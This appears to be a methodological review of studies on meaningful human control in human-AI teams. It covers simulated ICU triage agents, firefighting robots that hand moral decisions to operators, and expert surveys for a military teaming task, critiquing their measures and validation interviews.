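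The formula includes fitness, which the earlier one ignored. Oddly, the symptom scores lie exactly on the thresholds, so even the slightest negative priority moves a patient down a level. For example, if a participant has no preferences, a severely ill 65-year-old baker of average fitness loses 0.1 for age, scores 2.9 and goes to the ward, even if all three intensive care beds are empty.

### Measuring three kinds of control

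Van den Bosch and colleagues kept the earlier division of meaningful human control into subjective control (the human feels in control), normative control (the team follows the guidelines) and moral control (the team follows the human's own values).

To measure subjective control, the researchers asked participants after each round to rate four statements about keeping an overview, time pressure, whether their decisions were appropriate, and whether care was well distributed. They also showed participants four randomly chosen patients again and asked how content they were with each decision.

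The researchers measured normative control as the share of decisions that complied with the guidelines. Because the guidelines leave room for judgment, the researchers needed a key of acceptable decisions. They asked an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience to judge whether each of the three possible decisions complied for each of the 64 patients. This took him three hours, including breaks. He knew that beds were scarce but not how many were free when a patient arrived. The experiment therefore still depended on a domain professional, although none took part as a participant.

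The measure of moral control is based on what participants said after the solo round about whether age, gender, marital status and profession should matter when beds are scarce, and in which direction. If a participant favours a group, sending a member of that group to intensive care scores +1, to the ward 0, and home −1. The moral score is the average over the 16 patients.

One of the researchers' examples shows how the measures are related. The patient is a 62-year-old married nurse with average symptoms and low fitness. The participant would give priority to older people, women, married people and care workers. For this patient, the priorities add up to 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 3, so the agent gives her 2 + 3/5 = 2.6 and would send her to the ward. Suppose a participant deciding without the agent also sends her to the ward, and the ward is the only correct answer in the key.

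- Subjective control: she may be one of the four patients whom the participant sees again, and the participant might be quite content with the decision.
- Normative control: the decision complies. Had the ward been full and the participant sent her home, it would have counted as a violation, although no acceptable bed was left.
- Moral control: the decision scores 0, even though the participant favours her on all four grounds.

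To score +1, the participant would have to put a moderately ill woman in intensive care. The researchers note that this could violate the guidelines, because a sicker patient may need the bed later. They had told participants to follow the guidelines as closely as possible and to use their own judgment where the guidelines fell short. If a participant follows these instructions, the moral score mostly reflects how ill the favoured patients are.

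The nurse would get the same normative and moral scores under the autonomous pattern, where the participant does nothing. Van den Bosch and colleagues recognise this problem for compliance, which they call a weak measure because a team can follow the guidelines by coincidence.

### What the measures detected

The table gives the main results from Van den Bosch and colleagues. The chi-square values come from Friedman tests, which rank each person's ratings across the rounds and check whether some rounds consistently rank higher.

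| Measure | Overall test | Differences between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Moral load | χ²(3, N = 19) = 9.44, p < .05 | Lowest with the autonomous agent |
| Self-rated control | χ²(3, N = 19) = 6.17, not significant | None established |
| Contentment with decisions | χ²(3, N = 21) = 3.74, not significant | None established |
| Compliance with guidelines | F(3, 60) = 18.79, p < .05 | Highest with divided patients, lowest alone |
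| Agreement with stated values | F(3, 18) = 2.49, p = .09 | None established; all averages near zero |
| Simulated survivors | F(3, 18) = 33.7, p < .01 | Most with advice and divided patients |
| Likeability of the task | χ²(2, N = 21) = 10.3 | Lowest with the autonomous agent |
| Believability of the task | χ²(2, N = 21) = 9.46 | Lowest with the autonomous agent |

For likeability and believability the researchers print p < .001, but these chi-square values correspond to about .006 and .009. Both results remain significant.

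Moral load was lower with the autonomous agent than in the solo round (Z = −2.48), the advice round (Z = −2.86) or the divided-patients round (Z = −2.91). The last two differences would remain significant after a strict correction for six comparisons. Because the three patterns came in random order, fatigue is no longer a good explanation.

Moral load is the average of participants' ratings of four statements, only one of which is about feeling responsible for the patients. The other three concern choices the participants had to make, and with the autonomous agent they made none. Someone who answered 5 for responsibility and 1 for everything else would have an average of 2, so some of the drop comes from the wording. The researchers do not report the responsibility item separately. The professionals had reported slightly less responsibility with divided patients than with advice, but the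 lay participants' moral load did not differ significantly between those two rounds (Z = −0.77).

The two measures meant for subjective control showed no significant differences. Van den Bosch and colleagues still conclude that their subjective measures were sensitive enough, citing ratings of believability, engagement and moral load, which did differ but do not measure whether people felt in control. Two of the four control statements are about workload, and a person with nothing to do can easily keep an overview and feel no time pressure. The researchers also concede that participants could think care was well distributed without having controlled it. Participants' ratings suggested that they felt in control, yet many told the experiment leader that the task was difficult, and some worried whether they had done the right thing.

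Compliance averaged 54% across the rounds, but 100% was often impossible because the key ignored the shortage of beds. If seven patients in a series qualify only for intensive care and the three beds stay occupied once filled, four of the 16 decisions must violate the key, and the best possible score is 75%. With nine such patients, it is about 63%. A difference like that between the series would look like an effect of the team design. The researchers could have calculated the best possible score for each series and reported compliance relative to it.

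The key also penalises planning ahead. Van den Bosch and colleagues report that many participants learned to send a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to save an intensive care bed for someone sicker. This violates the guidelines for that patient but may serve the whole group better. The researchers could not check whether the strategy worked, because the expert had judged each patient in isolation.

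They attribute the low compliance of the autonomous agent to the human's lack of influence. The formula may also have lowered compliance, since it can refuse intensive care to a severely ill patient while beds are free. The divided-patients pattern used the same formula and had the highest compliance, but participants there could take over patients and may have corrected some of the formula's mistakes.

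The moral measure failed, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants' decisions showed no relation to their stated values. The autonomous agent scored −0.14 on average, although its formula included those values. If the measure cannot detect a person's values in a program written to apply them, it is unlikely to detect them in the person's own decisions. Van den Bosch and colleagues mainly blame the blunt questions, which they think did not make people reflect deeply, and suggest dialogue or more immersive situations instead. Better questions would not fix the scoring, though, because sending home a favoured patient with mild symptoms would still count as a failure to act on one's values.

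### When one condition is less believable

Participants found the task less believable with the autonomous agent than with the advice agent (Z = −2.3) or with divided patients (Z = −2.4). These ratings fill a gap in the first study, though they come from people who had never worked in medicine. It is unclear what the participants doubted. They may have thought that no hospital would allow such an agent, that no doctor would sit and watch it, or that the program was not using their answers.

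Any of these doubts creates a confound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that participants who believe in a round report a moral load of 4 and those who doubt it report 2, whatever the agent does. If 18 of 21 believe in the advice round and only 11 believe in the autonomous round, the averages are 3.7 and 3.0. Moral load drops by more than half a point even though losing authority had no effect. Disbelief can also hide an effect. A participant who thinks the autonomous agent is absurd may not mind lacking control over it, so the ratings of felt control would not show the loss that a real doctor would feel keenly.

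Researchers could look only at participants who found all the rounds equally believable, but few of the 21 might remain, and they might be unusually trusting. People may also have found the task unbelievable because they were bored. Varying believability deliberately would be better. Half the participants could learn how a hospital tested and approved the autonomous agent and what the supervising doctor's role is, while the other half use the same agent without this background. If the first group finds it more believable but reports the same moral load, disbelief is probably not the cause.

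Some of the disbelief may be impossible to remove, since people who think a machine should not choose who gets a bed may also find it hard to imagine one doing so. The professionals disliked the autonomous agent too. But a doctor whose hospital had installed one could not dismiss it as implausible, and might feel a responsibility that the simulation did not evoke.

### Biased advice

None of these measures shows whether people reject bad advice. *Intelligent decision support in medical triage* (van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) reports a related experiment that addressed this more directly. Participants triaged patients in a simulated pandemic with an agent that gave them advice and extra information about the patients. The advice was sound in one condition and biased in the other, to test whether participants would neutralise the bias. The exploratory results suggest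 that people may not have enough control to do so.

The article closely matches *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, the thesis mentioned earlier, in design and result, so the two should probably not count as independent evidence. The agents in the thesis gave no explanations, so its experiment tested the advice pattern with one safeguard missing. Van der Waa and colleagues had warned that the pattern needs both accurate advice and accurate explanations, because people may otherwise drift towards wrong decisions without knowing it.

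Comparing decisions made with sound and biased advice can show that bias changes decisions, which ratings of trust or control cannot show. It is harder to say why participants followed the biased advice. They may not have noticed the bias, or may have noticed it but lacked the time to object. Bias is also hard to recognise in triage if the official guidelines favour some groups, as the Dutch ones do.

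In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, lay people judged how urgently someone needed care with the help of a symptom-assessment app or ChatGPT, and often ignored incorrect recommendations, especially from ChatGPT. Most adults have had to decide whether to see a doctor, but few have allocated intensive care beds. So even among lay people, reliance on advice in one task is a poor guide to reliance in another.

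### Which conclusions carry over to professionals

The lay study is most useful for finding faults in the measures. The answer key doesn't account for available beds, whoever takes the test, and the moral score would misrepresent a doctor's decisions in the same way as a student's. Researchers can find such problems with lay people before asking busy professionals for two hours of their time.

Sensitivity, the ability of a measure to detect a difference that exists, may carry over as well. If compliance changes with the team design among lay people, it could also change among doctors. But doctors might know the guidelines so well that they comply equally under every design, leaving no difference to detect. The lack of differences in felt control among 21 lay people doesn't prove that the questions would fail with professionals, who can compare the simulation with their real experience of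 being in charge of patients.

There is less reason to trust the levels. Lay participants' 54% compliance is almost no evidence of how often doctors would comply. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that people with medical training and triage experience would control the agent better. The lay participants had to learn triage and an unfamiliar agent at the same time, so some of their apparent difficulty in controlling the agent may have been difficulty with triage.

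Felt responsibility is probably even harder to transfer. The researchers describe participants' opinions as those of people projecting themselves into the role of a physician. These participants can feel sorry for a simulated patient, but they have no professional duty to draw on and no colleagues to face afterwards. The role is also simplified, because in a Dutch hospital a team would make these choices. A lone participant might feel more responsible than a member of a team, or less responsible than a real doctor, and the study can't separate the two effects.

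There is at least some evidence on reliance from physicians. *Do as AI say* gave them diagnostic advice that supposedly came from either an AI system or a colleague, and physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice. Those with less expertise in the task were particularly inclined to agree. Lay participants may therefore correctly show that a problem exists but exaggerate its size, so it is risky to use their results to decide how much wrong advice a hospital could tolerate.

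Comparing the two triage studies doesn't show how much the participants' background matters, because the agents, the order of the rounds and the instructions also differed. For example, the researchers warned the lay participants that the agent's advice came from preliminary data and might contain errors, whereas many of the professionals had thought the advice was the opinion of other doctors. If lay people relied on the advice less, the warning could be the reason.

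A fair comparison between professionals and lay people would give both groups the same task. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment that did this with 438 clinicians and 516 lay people. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about men in mental health emergencies, and decided whether to send medical help or the police. Some had AI recommendations. The researchers randomly varied the men's race and religion, so the same summary could describe a different man to different participants. If decisions change with race or religion alone, they are biased, so researchers can detect the bias without an expert's answer key.

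The triage simulation could be used for a similar comparison of professionals and lay people. MATRX's *Meaningful Human Control over agents in a code black pandemic triage task* offers public code for a version with the same four conditions. Researchers could give both groups the same agents and instructions, and rotate the four series of patients so that no design is always paired with the same series.

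## Expert interviews and test runs for firefighting robots

Researchers who compare professionals with lay people must also decide which professionals to consult and what to ask them. Rotterdam's fire brigade uses remote-controlled robots in buildings too dangerous for its crews. An operator drives the robot using its cameras, which is hard in thick smoke. Ruben Verhagen, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, studied how such a robot could do more by itself while a person stays in control. He and his colleagues consulted specialists in human control, lay people and firefighters, and each group could judge something the others could not.

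### Experts in control, not in fires

*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) considers a robot that estimates how morally sensitive each situation is. It passes sensitive decisions, such as whether to risk a crew to save a victim, to the operator and makes the others itself. The operator supervises and can take over any decision. The researchers wanted a way to measure whether this gives the operator meaningful human control.

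The researchers held one online focus group of about 90 minutes with five experts. Two were computer scientists, and the others came from engineering, law and human factors (the study of how people work with machines). All five had published on meaningful human control, and four on how to measure it. The researchers do not describe any of them as a firefighter.

These experts can therefore judge the construct validity of a measure of human control, but only a firefighter can judge whether a simulation contains the decisions, smoke and time pressure of a real fire.

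Much of the discussion concerned the cascade approach, an existing method for scoring whether a system's actions can be traced to a responsible person. It scores four things in order: who exercises operational control, how involved the human is, how well the human understands the robot and can operate it, and how well the human understands their own moral responsibility. Each step keeps the lowest score so far, so a single low score limits the final result.

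The researchers illustrate this with two imaginary operators. One is overloaded and scores 0 for the ability to interact with the robot and 3 or 4 on everything else, which gives a final score of 0. The other is inexperienced and scores 2 for understanding the robot, interacting with it and understanding moral responsibility, which gives a final score of 2. The overloaded operator has the lower final score but only one problem, which fewer messages from the robot might solve.

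The experts mostly found the cascade approach useful. They advised looking at all the scores instead of only the final one, and they rejected the idea of a minimum passing score. The researchers do not say whether any of the five experts had helped develop the approach, which would be worth knowing because the field is so small.

The experts also changed the researchers' plans. One of the six statements put to the group was that a robot is still under meaningful human control if an overloaded operator knows that a decision is morally sensitive but fails to take it over. All five experts disagreed, because a person who cannot act in time lacks meaningful control. They also wanted to know why an operator had missed a decision, since poor training and a poorly designed robot call for different remedies. The researchers had set out to find a purely quantitative measure but ended up combining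 ratings, records of interventions, questions asked while the simulation is paused, and an interview afterwards.

Verhagen and colleagues worded their statements provocatively to get strong reactions. Disagreement with such statements is more informative than agreement, because an expert who agrees may only be accepting the researchers' framing. Another statement was that an operator's hit rate matters for meaningful human control but the true discovery rate does not. The hit rate is the share of necessary interventions that the operator makes, and the true discovery rate is the share of the operator's interventions that are necessary. Two experts agreed, one in nearly the same words as the statement.

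The researchers kept both the hit rate and the true discovery rate in the method they proposed. Suppose a robot wrongly keeps ten sensitive decisions and rightly keeps forty routine ones. An operator who takes over all fifty has a perfect hit rate but a true discovery rate of only 20%. The specialists could reasonably object that this operator has kept responsibility, but the operator is also doing the robot's work during a fire and may be too busy to notice the next victim.

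One person coded the transcript using reflexive thematic analysis, which treats the coder's interpretation as part of the method and does not aim for agreement between coders. The researchers list the single group and single coder as limitations, but defend both as deliberate choices for exploring a specialised subject. These choices are reasonable for collecting ideas but less so for counting how many experts accept a measure, because a phrase like "most participants" depends on one person's reading of a conversation in which the experts could influence each other.

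### An agent that hands over moral decisions

The same researchers tried out a version of this method in a simulated fire in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025). They recruited 72 people from their university and personal contacts. Most were between 25 and 34 and had a master's degree. Each participant supervised two simulated robots, Brutus and Titus, in two office buildings drawn as flat grids, and had up to 15 minutes per building to rescue the victims from 14 offices before it collapsed.

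Four kinds of decision came up:

- whether to keep searching for victims or switch to containing the fire
- whether to put out a fire or evacuate first when there were mildly injured victims in a burning office
- whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire
- whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim.

Firefighters from Rotterdam helped to make the task realistic. They named the four features they considered most important for each decision, such as the temperature or the number of victims. The researchers then asked 54 people, whose background they do not describe, to rate how morally sensitive various situations were from 0 to 6. From the answers they built a formula for each decision. For sending in firefighters to rescue a victim, it is

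M = 6.47 − 0.050 R − 1.91 T − 0.48 D,

where M is moral sensitivity and R is the number of minutes until the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire. Otherwise they are 0.

The less autonomous robot passed a decision to the participant if M was above 3.5, and the more autonomous one did so if M was above 5.0. Suppose the building may collapse in 30 minutes, the temperature is above the safety threshold and the victim is far from the source. M is then 6.47 − 1.5 = 4.97, so the less autonomous robot asks the participant what to do, while the more autonomous one decides by itself whether to send people in. The survey respondents had become uncomfortable with a machine making the decision when M reached about 4.2.

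The researchers used the survey results to partly override the firefighters' input. The survey described all four decisions as involving the duration of the fire, but the researchers removed duration from the formulas because it did not significantly predict the ratings. That makes sense if the aim is to predict how sensitive people find a situation. It doesn't show that duration is unimportant at a fire, and the researchers do not report asking the firefighters about the change.

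The task also lowers the stakes of the most serious decision. If a participant sends firefighters into conditions that are too dangerous, the firefighters always turn back, so the participant seems to lose little more than time by giving an order that could kill a real crew. This may be one reason to doubt that participants felt the weight of the decision as an officer would. An experienced firefighter would probably have noticed this problem quickly.

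#### What the participants did

Every participant worked with both robots but received only one kind of explanation. The robots always described the situation, the options and the predicted sensitivity. Some participants also received a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, while others received the possible good and bad consequences of each option, which the researchers had written by hand.

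Participants rated the less autonomous robot as more ethical and sincere, with an average moral trust of 5.81 out of 7 against 5.44 for the more autonomous one, but not as significantly more capable. They also agreed more often with how it divided the decisions. Participants took over decisions more often when the robots explained possible consequences than when they gave either of the other explanations. With the more autonomous robot, this difference grew once the sensitivity passed 4.1, which suggests that people weren't intervening indiscriminately.

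Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer being more involved to having a more autonomous robot. The participants' behaviour supports this better than their stated preferences, which are weaker evidence than they look. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference between the robots, although one robot passed 71% of the decisions to them and the other 19%. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one, and five had no preference. If people had no preference overall, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 11 would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

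The researchers also calculated a score for meaningful human control from five measures, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = min(experienced control, involvement, understanding of the robot, interaction with the robot, understanding of moral responsibility).

The average was 51% with the less autonomous robot and 47% with the more autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference.

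It is doubtful that this score measures meaningful human control. The score is the lowest of five measures, and in almost 60% of cases the lowest was either involvement or understanding of the robot. Both came from multiple-choice questions asked during pauses. Some questions tested whether the participant understood the robot's rules, but others asked in which office the robot had found a mildly injured man. A real operator might forget that, look at the map and still be fully in control. Taking the lowest measure also assumes that answering half the quiz questions correctly is as bad as giving a rating halfway up a questionnaire scale.

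The interaction measure favours the less autonomous robot by design. With that robot, a participant who never intervened made no mistakes, because the researchers counted only unnecessary interventions as errors. With the more autonomous robot, the same passive participant lost points for every decision with a sensitivity between 4.2 and 5.0. One can defend this scoring by arguing that a robot that asks more often needs less correction, but it means that part of the difference in "control" comes from how the researchers set the robots' thresholds rather than from what participants did.

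One questionnaire item could have helped to validate the task. Participants rated whether they had made decisions that they "would not want to make in real life", and the researchers averaged this rating with six other items to measure experienced control. A high rating on this item alone is ambiguous, because the participant may have faced a terrible choice that firefighters do face, or the simulation may have forced a choice that no firefighter would make. An interviewer could have distinguished these cases by asking a firefighter for an example. The researchers interviewed 22 participants about why they had or had not intervened, but none of the 22 took part as a firefighter.

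### A real robot in a cardboard building

In his dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) moves on to a physical robot. He and his colleagues built a system called TEAMS (Transparent and Explainable Autonomy for Mapping and Searching) after discussions with firefighters, who said that steering was their biggest problem. They wanted help with it but not a fully autonomous robot, and they thought they could recognise victims and doors themselves.

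With TEAMS, the operator marks doors, victims and obstacles on a map. A program then uses 22 rules to rate each nearby spot as the next destination, taking into account travel time, clutter and the distance to marked objects. It proposes the three highest-rated spots and shows a chart of the reasons. The operator chooses a spot and the robot drives there.

The researchers compared this with driving the robot by joystick. They used a small wheeled robot in two mock buildings, each with four rooms, six victims and 12 obstacles. The walls were moving boxes, the victims were waste bins with sad faces, and the obstacles were books. They blurred the camera image to imitate smoke. The setup looked little like a burning building, but the robot could really crash, and its camera could lag.

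#### Four people who operated it

Four lay participants used both systems, in varying order, for up to 15 minutes each. They faced away from the building so that they had to rely on the screen.

They crashed less often with TEAMS (median 0.5 times, range 0 to 3) than when driving (median three times, range 1 to 9). But with TEAMS they also searched fewer of the four rooms (median 1.5, compared with 3.5 when driving) and found fewer of the six victims (median two, compared with 4.5). The ranges overlap widely, and Verhagen rightly treats the numbers as descriptive because only four people took part.

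In interviews afterwards, all four said that the robot was hard to steer properly by joystick and that TEAMS gave them more and easier control. Three said that TEAMS took more practice. Two complained that it limited them to three destinations, and two barely used the chart that explained the suggestions.

They may have been reacting to this particular joystick. Each press moved the robot a short fixed distance, further presses were queued, and the researchers used the default settings. Two participants also noticed a delay in the camera image. If the brigade's own robots respond more smoothly, the comparison makes remote driving look worse than it is. Somebody who drives those robots could have tried the controls and told the researchers within minutes whether they do.

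#### Twenty-six people who watched

Another 26 lay people watched screen recordings of the researchers operating both systems and rated them. The results were nearly the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

| Average rating | Remote driving | TEAMS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's workload (0 to 100) | 38.6 | 49.6 | Significant |
| Operator's awareness of the situation | 22.4 | 19.3 | Significant |
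| Usability (0 to 100) | 64.6 | 47.0 | Significant |
| Trust in the robot's performance (0 to 7) | 5.8 | 5.5 | Not significant |

Verhagen also reports a significant preference for remote driving, with an average of 1.31 on a scale from −3 to +3. But he describes positive numbers on this scale as a preference for TEAMS. The sign is probably reversed in either the average or the description of the scale, because 16 of the 26 wrote that remote driving seemed easier and more intuitive. Four praised the combination of human and robot intelligence in TEAMS.

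#### One expert who watched

One domain expert with experience driving firefighting robots watched the same videos. He gave no ratings to compare with the averages in the table. In an interview, he said that steering by camera in smoke is a burden and that TEAMS would reduce the workload and improve efficiency. He liked that TEAMS leaves the recognition of victims and doors to the operator, and he suggested adding a full manual control option.

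He also said that crews might sometimes leave the victims for the moment and map the whole building first, which the lay participants could hardly have known. The program's rules instead make spots near a victim more attractive, and counting victims found would penalise an operator who mapped first. This fault in content affects both the system and how the researchers scored it.

His opinion on efficiency warrants more caution. In the only runs with performance figures, people using TEAMS searched fewer rooms and found fewer victims. They were beginners, and trained operators might do better, but an expert's impression from a video isn't enough to show that.

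### What operating and watching can each test

The operators and the expert agreed that remote driving is burdensome, that suggested destinations help, and that three suggestions are sometimes too few. The people who only watched disagreed with both about which system is easier. All three groups had some concern about complexity. Operators and viewers thought TEAMS would take longer to learn, and the expert warned against making it too complicated.

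Verhagen concludes that videos rated by lay people are poor substitutes for real interaction in studies of teamwork with a robot. One viewer gave a good reason: "the operator made teleoperation seem a lot easier". Someone who watches the robot turn smoothly into a doorway doesn't experience the mistakes a beginner would make at the controls.

The study cannot show that watching caused the difference, though. The operators saw a 10-minute video explaining TEAMS before they began, but the description of the video study mentions no such introduction. The viewers may have found the screen overloaded because nobody had explained it to them. The videos also ran at 1.6 times normal speed, which left less time to read. At normal speed, the TEAMS recording would last about eight and a half minutes and the driving one about five, so viewers may also have noticed that TEAMS was slower.

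Verhagen also compares two different kinds of evidence, the viewers' scores and the operators' comments. The operators filled in the same questionnaires, but he used their scores only as prompts for the interviews. Four scores per question would not have proved much, but they would have shown whether the operators rated TEAMS as less work or only spoke of it more warmly.

A better comparison would give everyone the same introduction and have each participant operate the robot and watch a recording at normal speed. Half would operate the robot first, and half would watch the recording first. If people rate driving as easier after watching it than after doing it, the video itself makes driving look easier than it is.

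Watching a video still has advantages. It gives the researcher more experimental control, because every viewer sees the same events. The video can include a rare event, such as the robot missing a victim, that might not occur in ten live sessions. An expert can pause it and say what is wrong with the smoke, the building or the order of actions. It is also much easier to get half an hour of a firefighter's time than two hours, and the firefighter doesn't need to learn the controls.

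Participants need to operate the robot themselves if a study is to draw conclusions about behaviour. A viewer can say whether an operator should have intervened, but can't show whether they would have noticed in time themselves while steering, reading and listening. Delays, fatigue and learning also become apparent only in use. So does a sense of responsibility, since a viewer has not sent anyone anywhere. However, researchers have less experimental control when participants operate the robot, because someone who happens to crash early may judge everything afterwards more harshly.

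The expert's interview suggests that experience can make up for part of what a video leaves out. He could compare the recording with robots he had driven, which the lay viewers could not do. But he was one person, and he differed from them in other ways, including his age and being interviewed instead of filling in scales. To test whether experience helps, Verhagen proposes having enough domain experts rate the videos.

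### The limits that Verhagen acknowledges

In his dissertation, Verhagen says simplified agents, approximate settings and lay participants limit the ecological validity of his studies. He chose them because they suit controlled experiments on general ideas, and because enough domain experts are hard to recruit and train. He argues that his interactive simulations are at least more faithful than written scenarios or videos, since participants act in real time.

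He is more cautious here than he and his co-authors were in 2025, when they argued that high stakes and time pressure made their findings more ecologically valid. Participants in that simulation faced real time pressure, but the stakes were fictional, and they lost nothing if a simulated victim died.

TEAMS has not yet run on the brigade's robots or at its training grounds, and Verhagen recommends this as the next test. He also notes that most of his sessions lasted 10 to 15 minutes, too short to see how trust develops over repeated use, and that he studied only one person with one robot. The one-person limit is less of a problem for Rotterdam, where one operator currently drives one robot, but it would matter if one person navigated while another looked for victims, as the expert suggested.

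### How to run a validation interview

None of these studies included an interview mainly meant to find out whether the task resembled firefighting, but their strengths and gaps suggest how to conduct one.

**Experts should have recent practice and no stake in the result.** For a task about steering, they should be people who have recently driven a robot at an incident or in training, and for a task about sending in crews, people who give such orders. Firefighters who helped to design the system can explain what they intended, but they may judge their own ideas too leniently. Verhagen found his expert through his professional network and does not say whether the expert had taken part in the design discussions. Researchers should report whether each expert took part in the design and how many experts they asked. A fault that three in ten professionals would mention has a 30% chance of coming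 up with one expert and an 83% chance with five.

The experts should first complete the full-length task with the AI, under the same instructions as the participants. If the study will include wrong suggestions from the AI, this session should include at least one. The interviewer should not reveal the hypotheses until the end. Unless the experts think aloud, as the professionals did in the triage study, a recording of their session can help them remember particular moments.

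The interviewer should ask operators what they did in the task that they would never do in reality. This is more useful than asking for a realism score, because operators have to describe a specific event. The interviewer should also ask what they would normally have done that the task did not allow. An operator might say that he would never drive past a closed door without marking it, or that he would have radioed the crew outside.

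For each way the simulation departs from real work, the interviewer needs to find out what the expert would have done instead, what information was missing, and whether the difference would have changed the decision. Waste bins with sad faces look absurd but may not affect where anyone steers, whereas a crew that always turns back from danger could change how readily people send it in. The expert can describe how a departure affects the work, and the researcher has to decide whether it undermines the intended conclusion.

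**Use neutral questions.** A leading question contains the answer the researcher hopes for, or takes for granted something the expert has not said.

| Leading | Neutral |
|---|---|
| How realistic did you find the smoke? | What could you see, and how does that compare with the last time you drove through smoke? |
| Did the explanations help you to decide? | What did you look at before you chose? |
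| Wouldn't you normally send in a crew at that point? | What would you have done next at a real fire? |
| Did you feel responsible for the victims? | What was on your mind when the robot made that decision itself? |
| Is there anything small we should improve? | What would have to change before you would use this to study your colleagues? |

Provocative statements like those in the focus group can be useful at the end, after the expert has given an unprompted account, because someone who has just described a serious fault is less likely to agree politely that there are none.

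**Code the answers independently.** Two people should sort the answers without seeing each other's work, and at least one should have had no part in building the task. They can then check their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of answers they coded alike and pₑ is the share they would be expected to code alike by chance. If two coders agree on 80% of answers and chance would produce 50%, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

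In the TEAMS study, Verhagen and a second coder reached a kappa of 0.71 for the operators' interviews, 0.82 for the viewers' comments and 0.91 for the expert's interview, which had only eight extracts. A single disagreement in eight would limit kappa to 0.875, because kappa can't be higher than the raw agreement, so the coders must have been able to give an extract more than one code. With so few extracts, printing the disagreements would be more informative. High agreement shows only that the two coders understood the expert in the same way, and the expert may still be wrong about how colleagues would behave.

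For every departure, the researchers should record who raised it and what they changed, or why they changed nothing. In the 2025 study, this record would have included the duration of the fire, with the firefighters' reasons for including it and the statistical reason for removing it. The researchers should then show the revised task to someone new, since the original experts may be pleased to see their suggestions adopted. Surveying professionals before building the simulation can prevent some of these revisions.

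## Military tasks designed from the advice of soldiers and researchers

Sonalysts, an American company that develops simulations and training software, wanted a simulated task for studying how to train people to work in teams with AI. Before building anything, it asked military experts and researchers what such a task should contain, and it published their advice in 2023. Changes are easiest at this stage, when adding a missing feature means adding a line to a list. Researchers can later check the finished task against the same list.

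The drawback is that the experts can react only to a description. The company's military experts had to advise on a form of command that did not exist yet and on AI teammates that none of them had worked with.

### Two surveys

Sonalysts modeled its task on Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), an American military concept for connecting the sensors of every service so that commanders can decide in hours instead of days. Commanders would probably need AI to cope with that much data. The company wanted an unclassified task that required similar teamwork and that people with little or no military background could learn, not a copy of JADC2.

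The first of three reports titled *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of 12 military experts with command and control experience. The experts rated proposed task features from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also answered open questions, such as how JADC2 teams are organised, which unclassified task would resemble their work, what researchers should measure, and what would make them trust or distrust an autonomous teammate.

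One expert tried out the survey while a researcher watched. Few respondents were likely to know JADC2 at first hand, so the researchers then softened the instructions, telling respondents to draw on their general experience of planning and command. Five of the 12 still answered the question about team organisation with some version of "I don't know". Many seemed to think the purpose was to evaluate JADC2, which affects how to interpret their requests for realism.

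The second report in the series, also by McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023), describes a survey of researchers who study human-AI teams. Of the 19 invited, 11 answered at least part of it and eight finished. Respondents described a study they would like to run, the variables they would collect, and the features they would need.

For the open questions in both surveys, the two lead researchers separately reduced each answer to a short phrase. They then agreed on a list of themes and matched every answer to it. They do not report how often they disagreed before settling on the list, but they print the answers in an appendix, so readers can repeat the coding.

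### The features they requested

Both groups wanted interdependence, meaning that team members need each other to finish the task. All 12 military experts agreed that the task must require the kind of coordination and decision-making expected in JADC2. Of the task features they rated, the researchers gave the highest average rating, 4.18, to opportunities to practise and assess coordination.

The military experts also wanted complex tasks, with time pressure, surprises, hostile acts, and more data than a team can comfortably handle, relevant and irrelevant mixed together. One researcher wanted a task complex enough that the AI teammates would perform imperfectly, which is necessary for any study of appropriate reliance.

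The researchers gave some of their highest ratings to data capture, averaging about 4.6 for recording operators' actions and the system's state. The military experts cared more about whether a message reached the right person in time and whether the team chose a good course of action.

Small changes in wording affected the answers. Seven of the 12 military experts agreed that the task environment must support "the ability to modulate task uncertainty", and three disagreed. Eight agreed that tasks should have "different levels of uncertainty", and one disagreed. The two requests are nearly the same, so a difference of one or two experts between features means very little.

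### Where the two groups differed

The military experts were more willing than the researchers to accept a task from outside the military, according to slides by McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues that compare the surveys. The experts suggested disaster response, wilderness rescue, and a paintball-style game of capture the flag in which a commander directs players in the field. The researchers preferred specific military cases.

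The soldiers, who knew the work best, cared less than the researchers about whether the task looked military, perhaps because they could more easily see which parts of command a paintball game would preserve. The researchers may also have had practical reasons for their preference. Eight of the 11 worked in government laboratories, where a study of capture the flag is probably harder to justify to a sponsor. But the researchers did not all agree. When asked whether the task must be "isomorphic with military operations", they gave answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and McCarthy and colleagues suspect that they interpreted "isomorphic" differently.

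The groups also differed about the AI. The researchers wanted teammates with adjustable reliability, transparency and authority, because experimenters vary those properties. The military experts were sceptical of having AI teammates at all. Eight of the 12 rejected the idea that humans and AI agents should have interchangeable roles, and two supported it. One wrote that the law would never allow an autonomous teammate to replace a human in the decision to fire.

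In the researchers' survey, by contrast, all but one of those who answered agreed that it should be easy to specify which roles go to humans and which to agents. Sonalysts later included this flexibility in its list of desirable features. It gives researchers experimental control, because they can put a human and then an agent in the same role while keeping everything else unchanged. But a study that puts an agent in a role no military would give it loses some content validity, and the researcher should at least report that most of the experts objected.

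#### Whose advice it was

All 12 experts had military backgrounds, but they were also employees of Sonalysts and colleagues of the researchers who questioned them. Each received a personal link that let the researchers follow their progress, and one began an answer by addressing the lead researcher by his first name.

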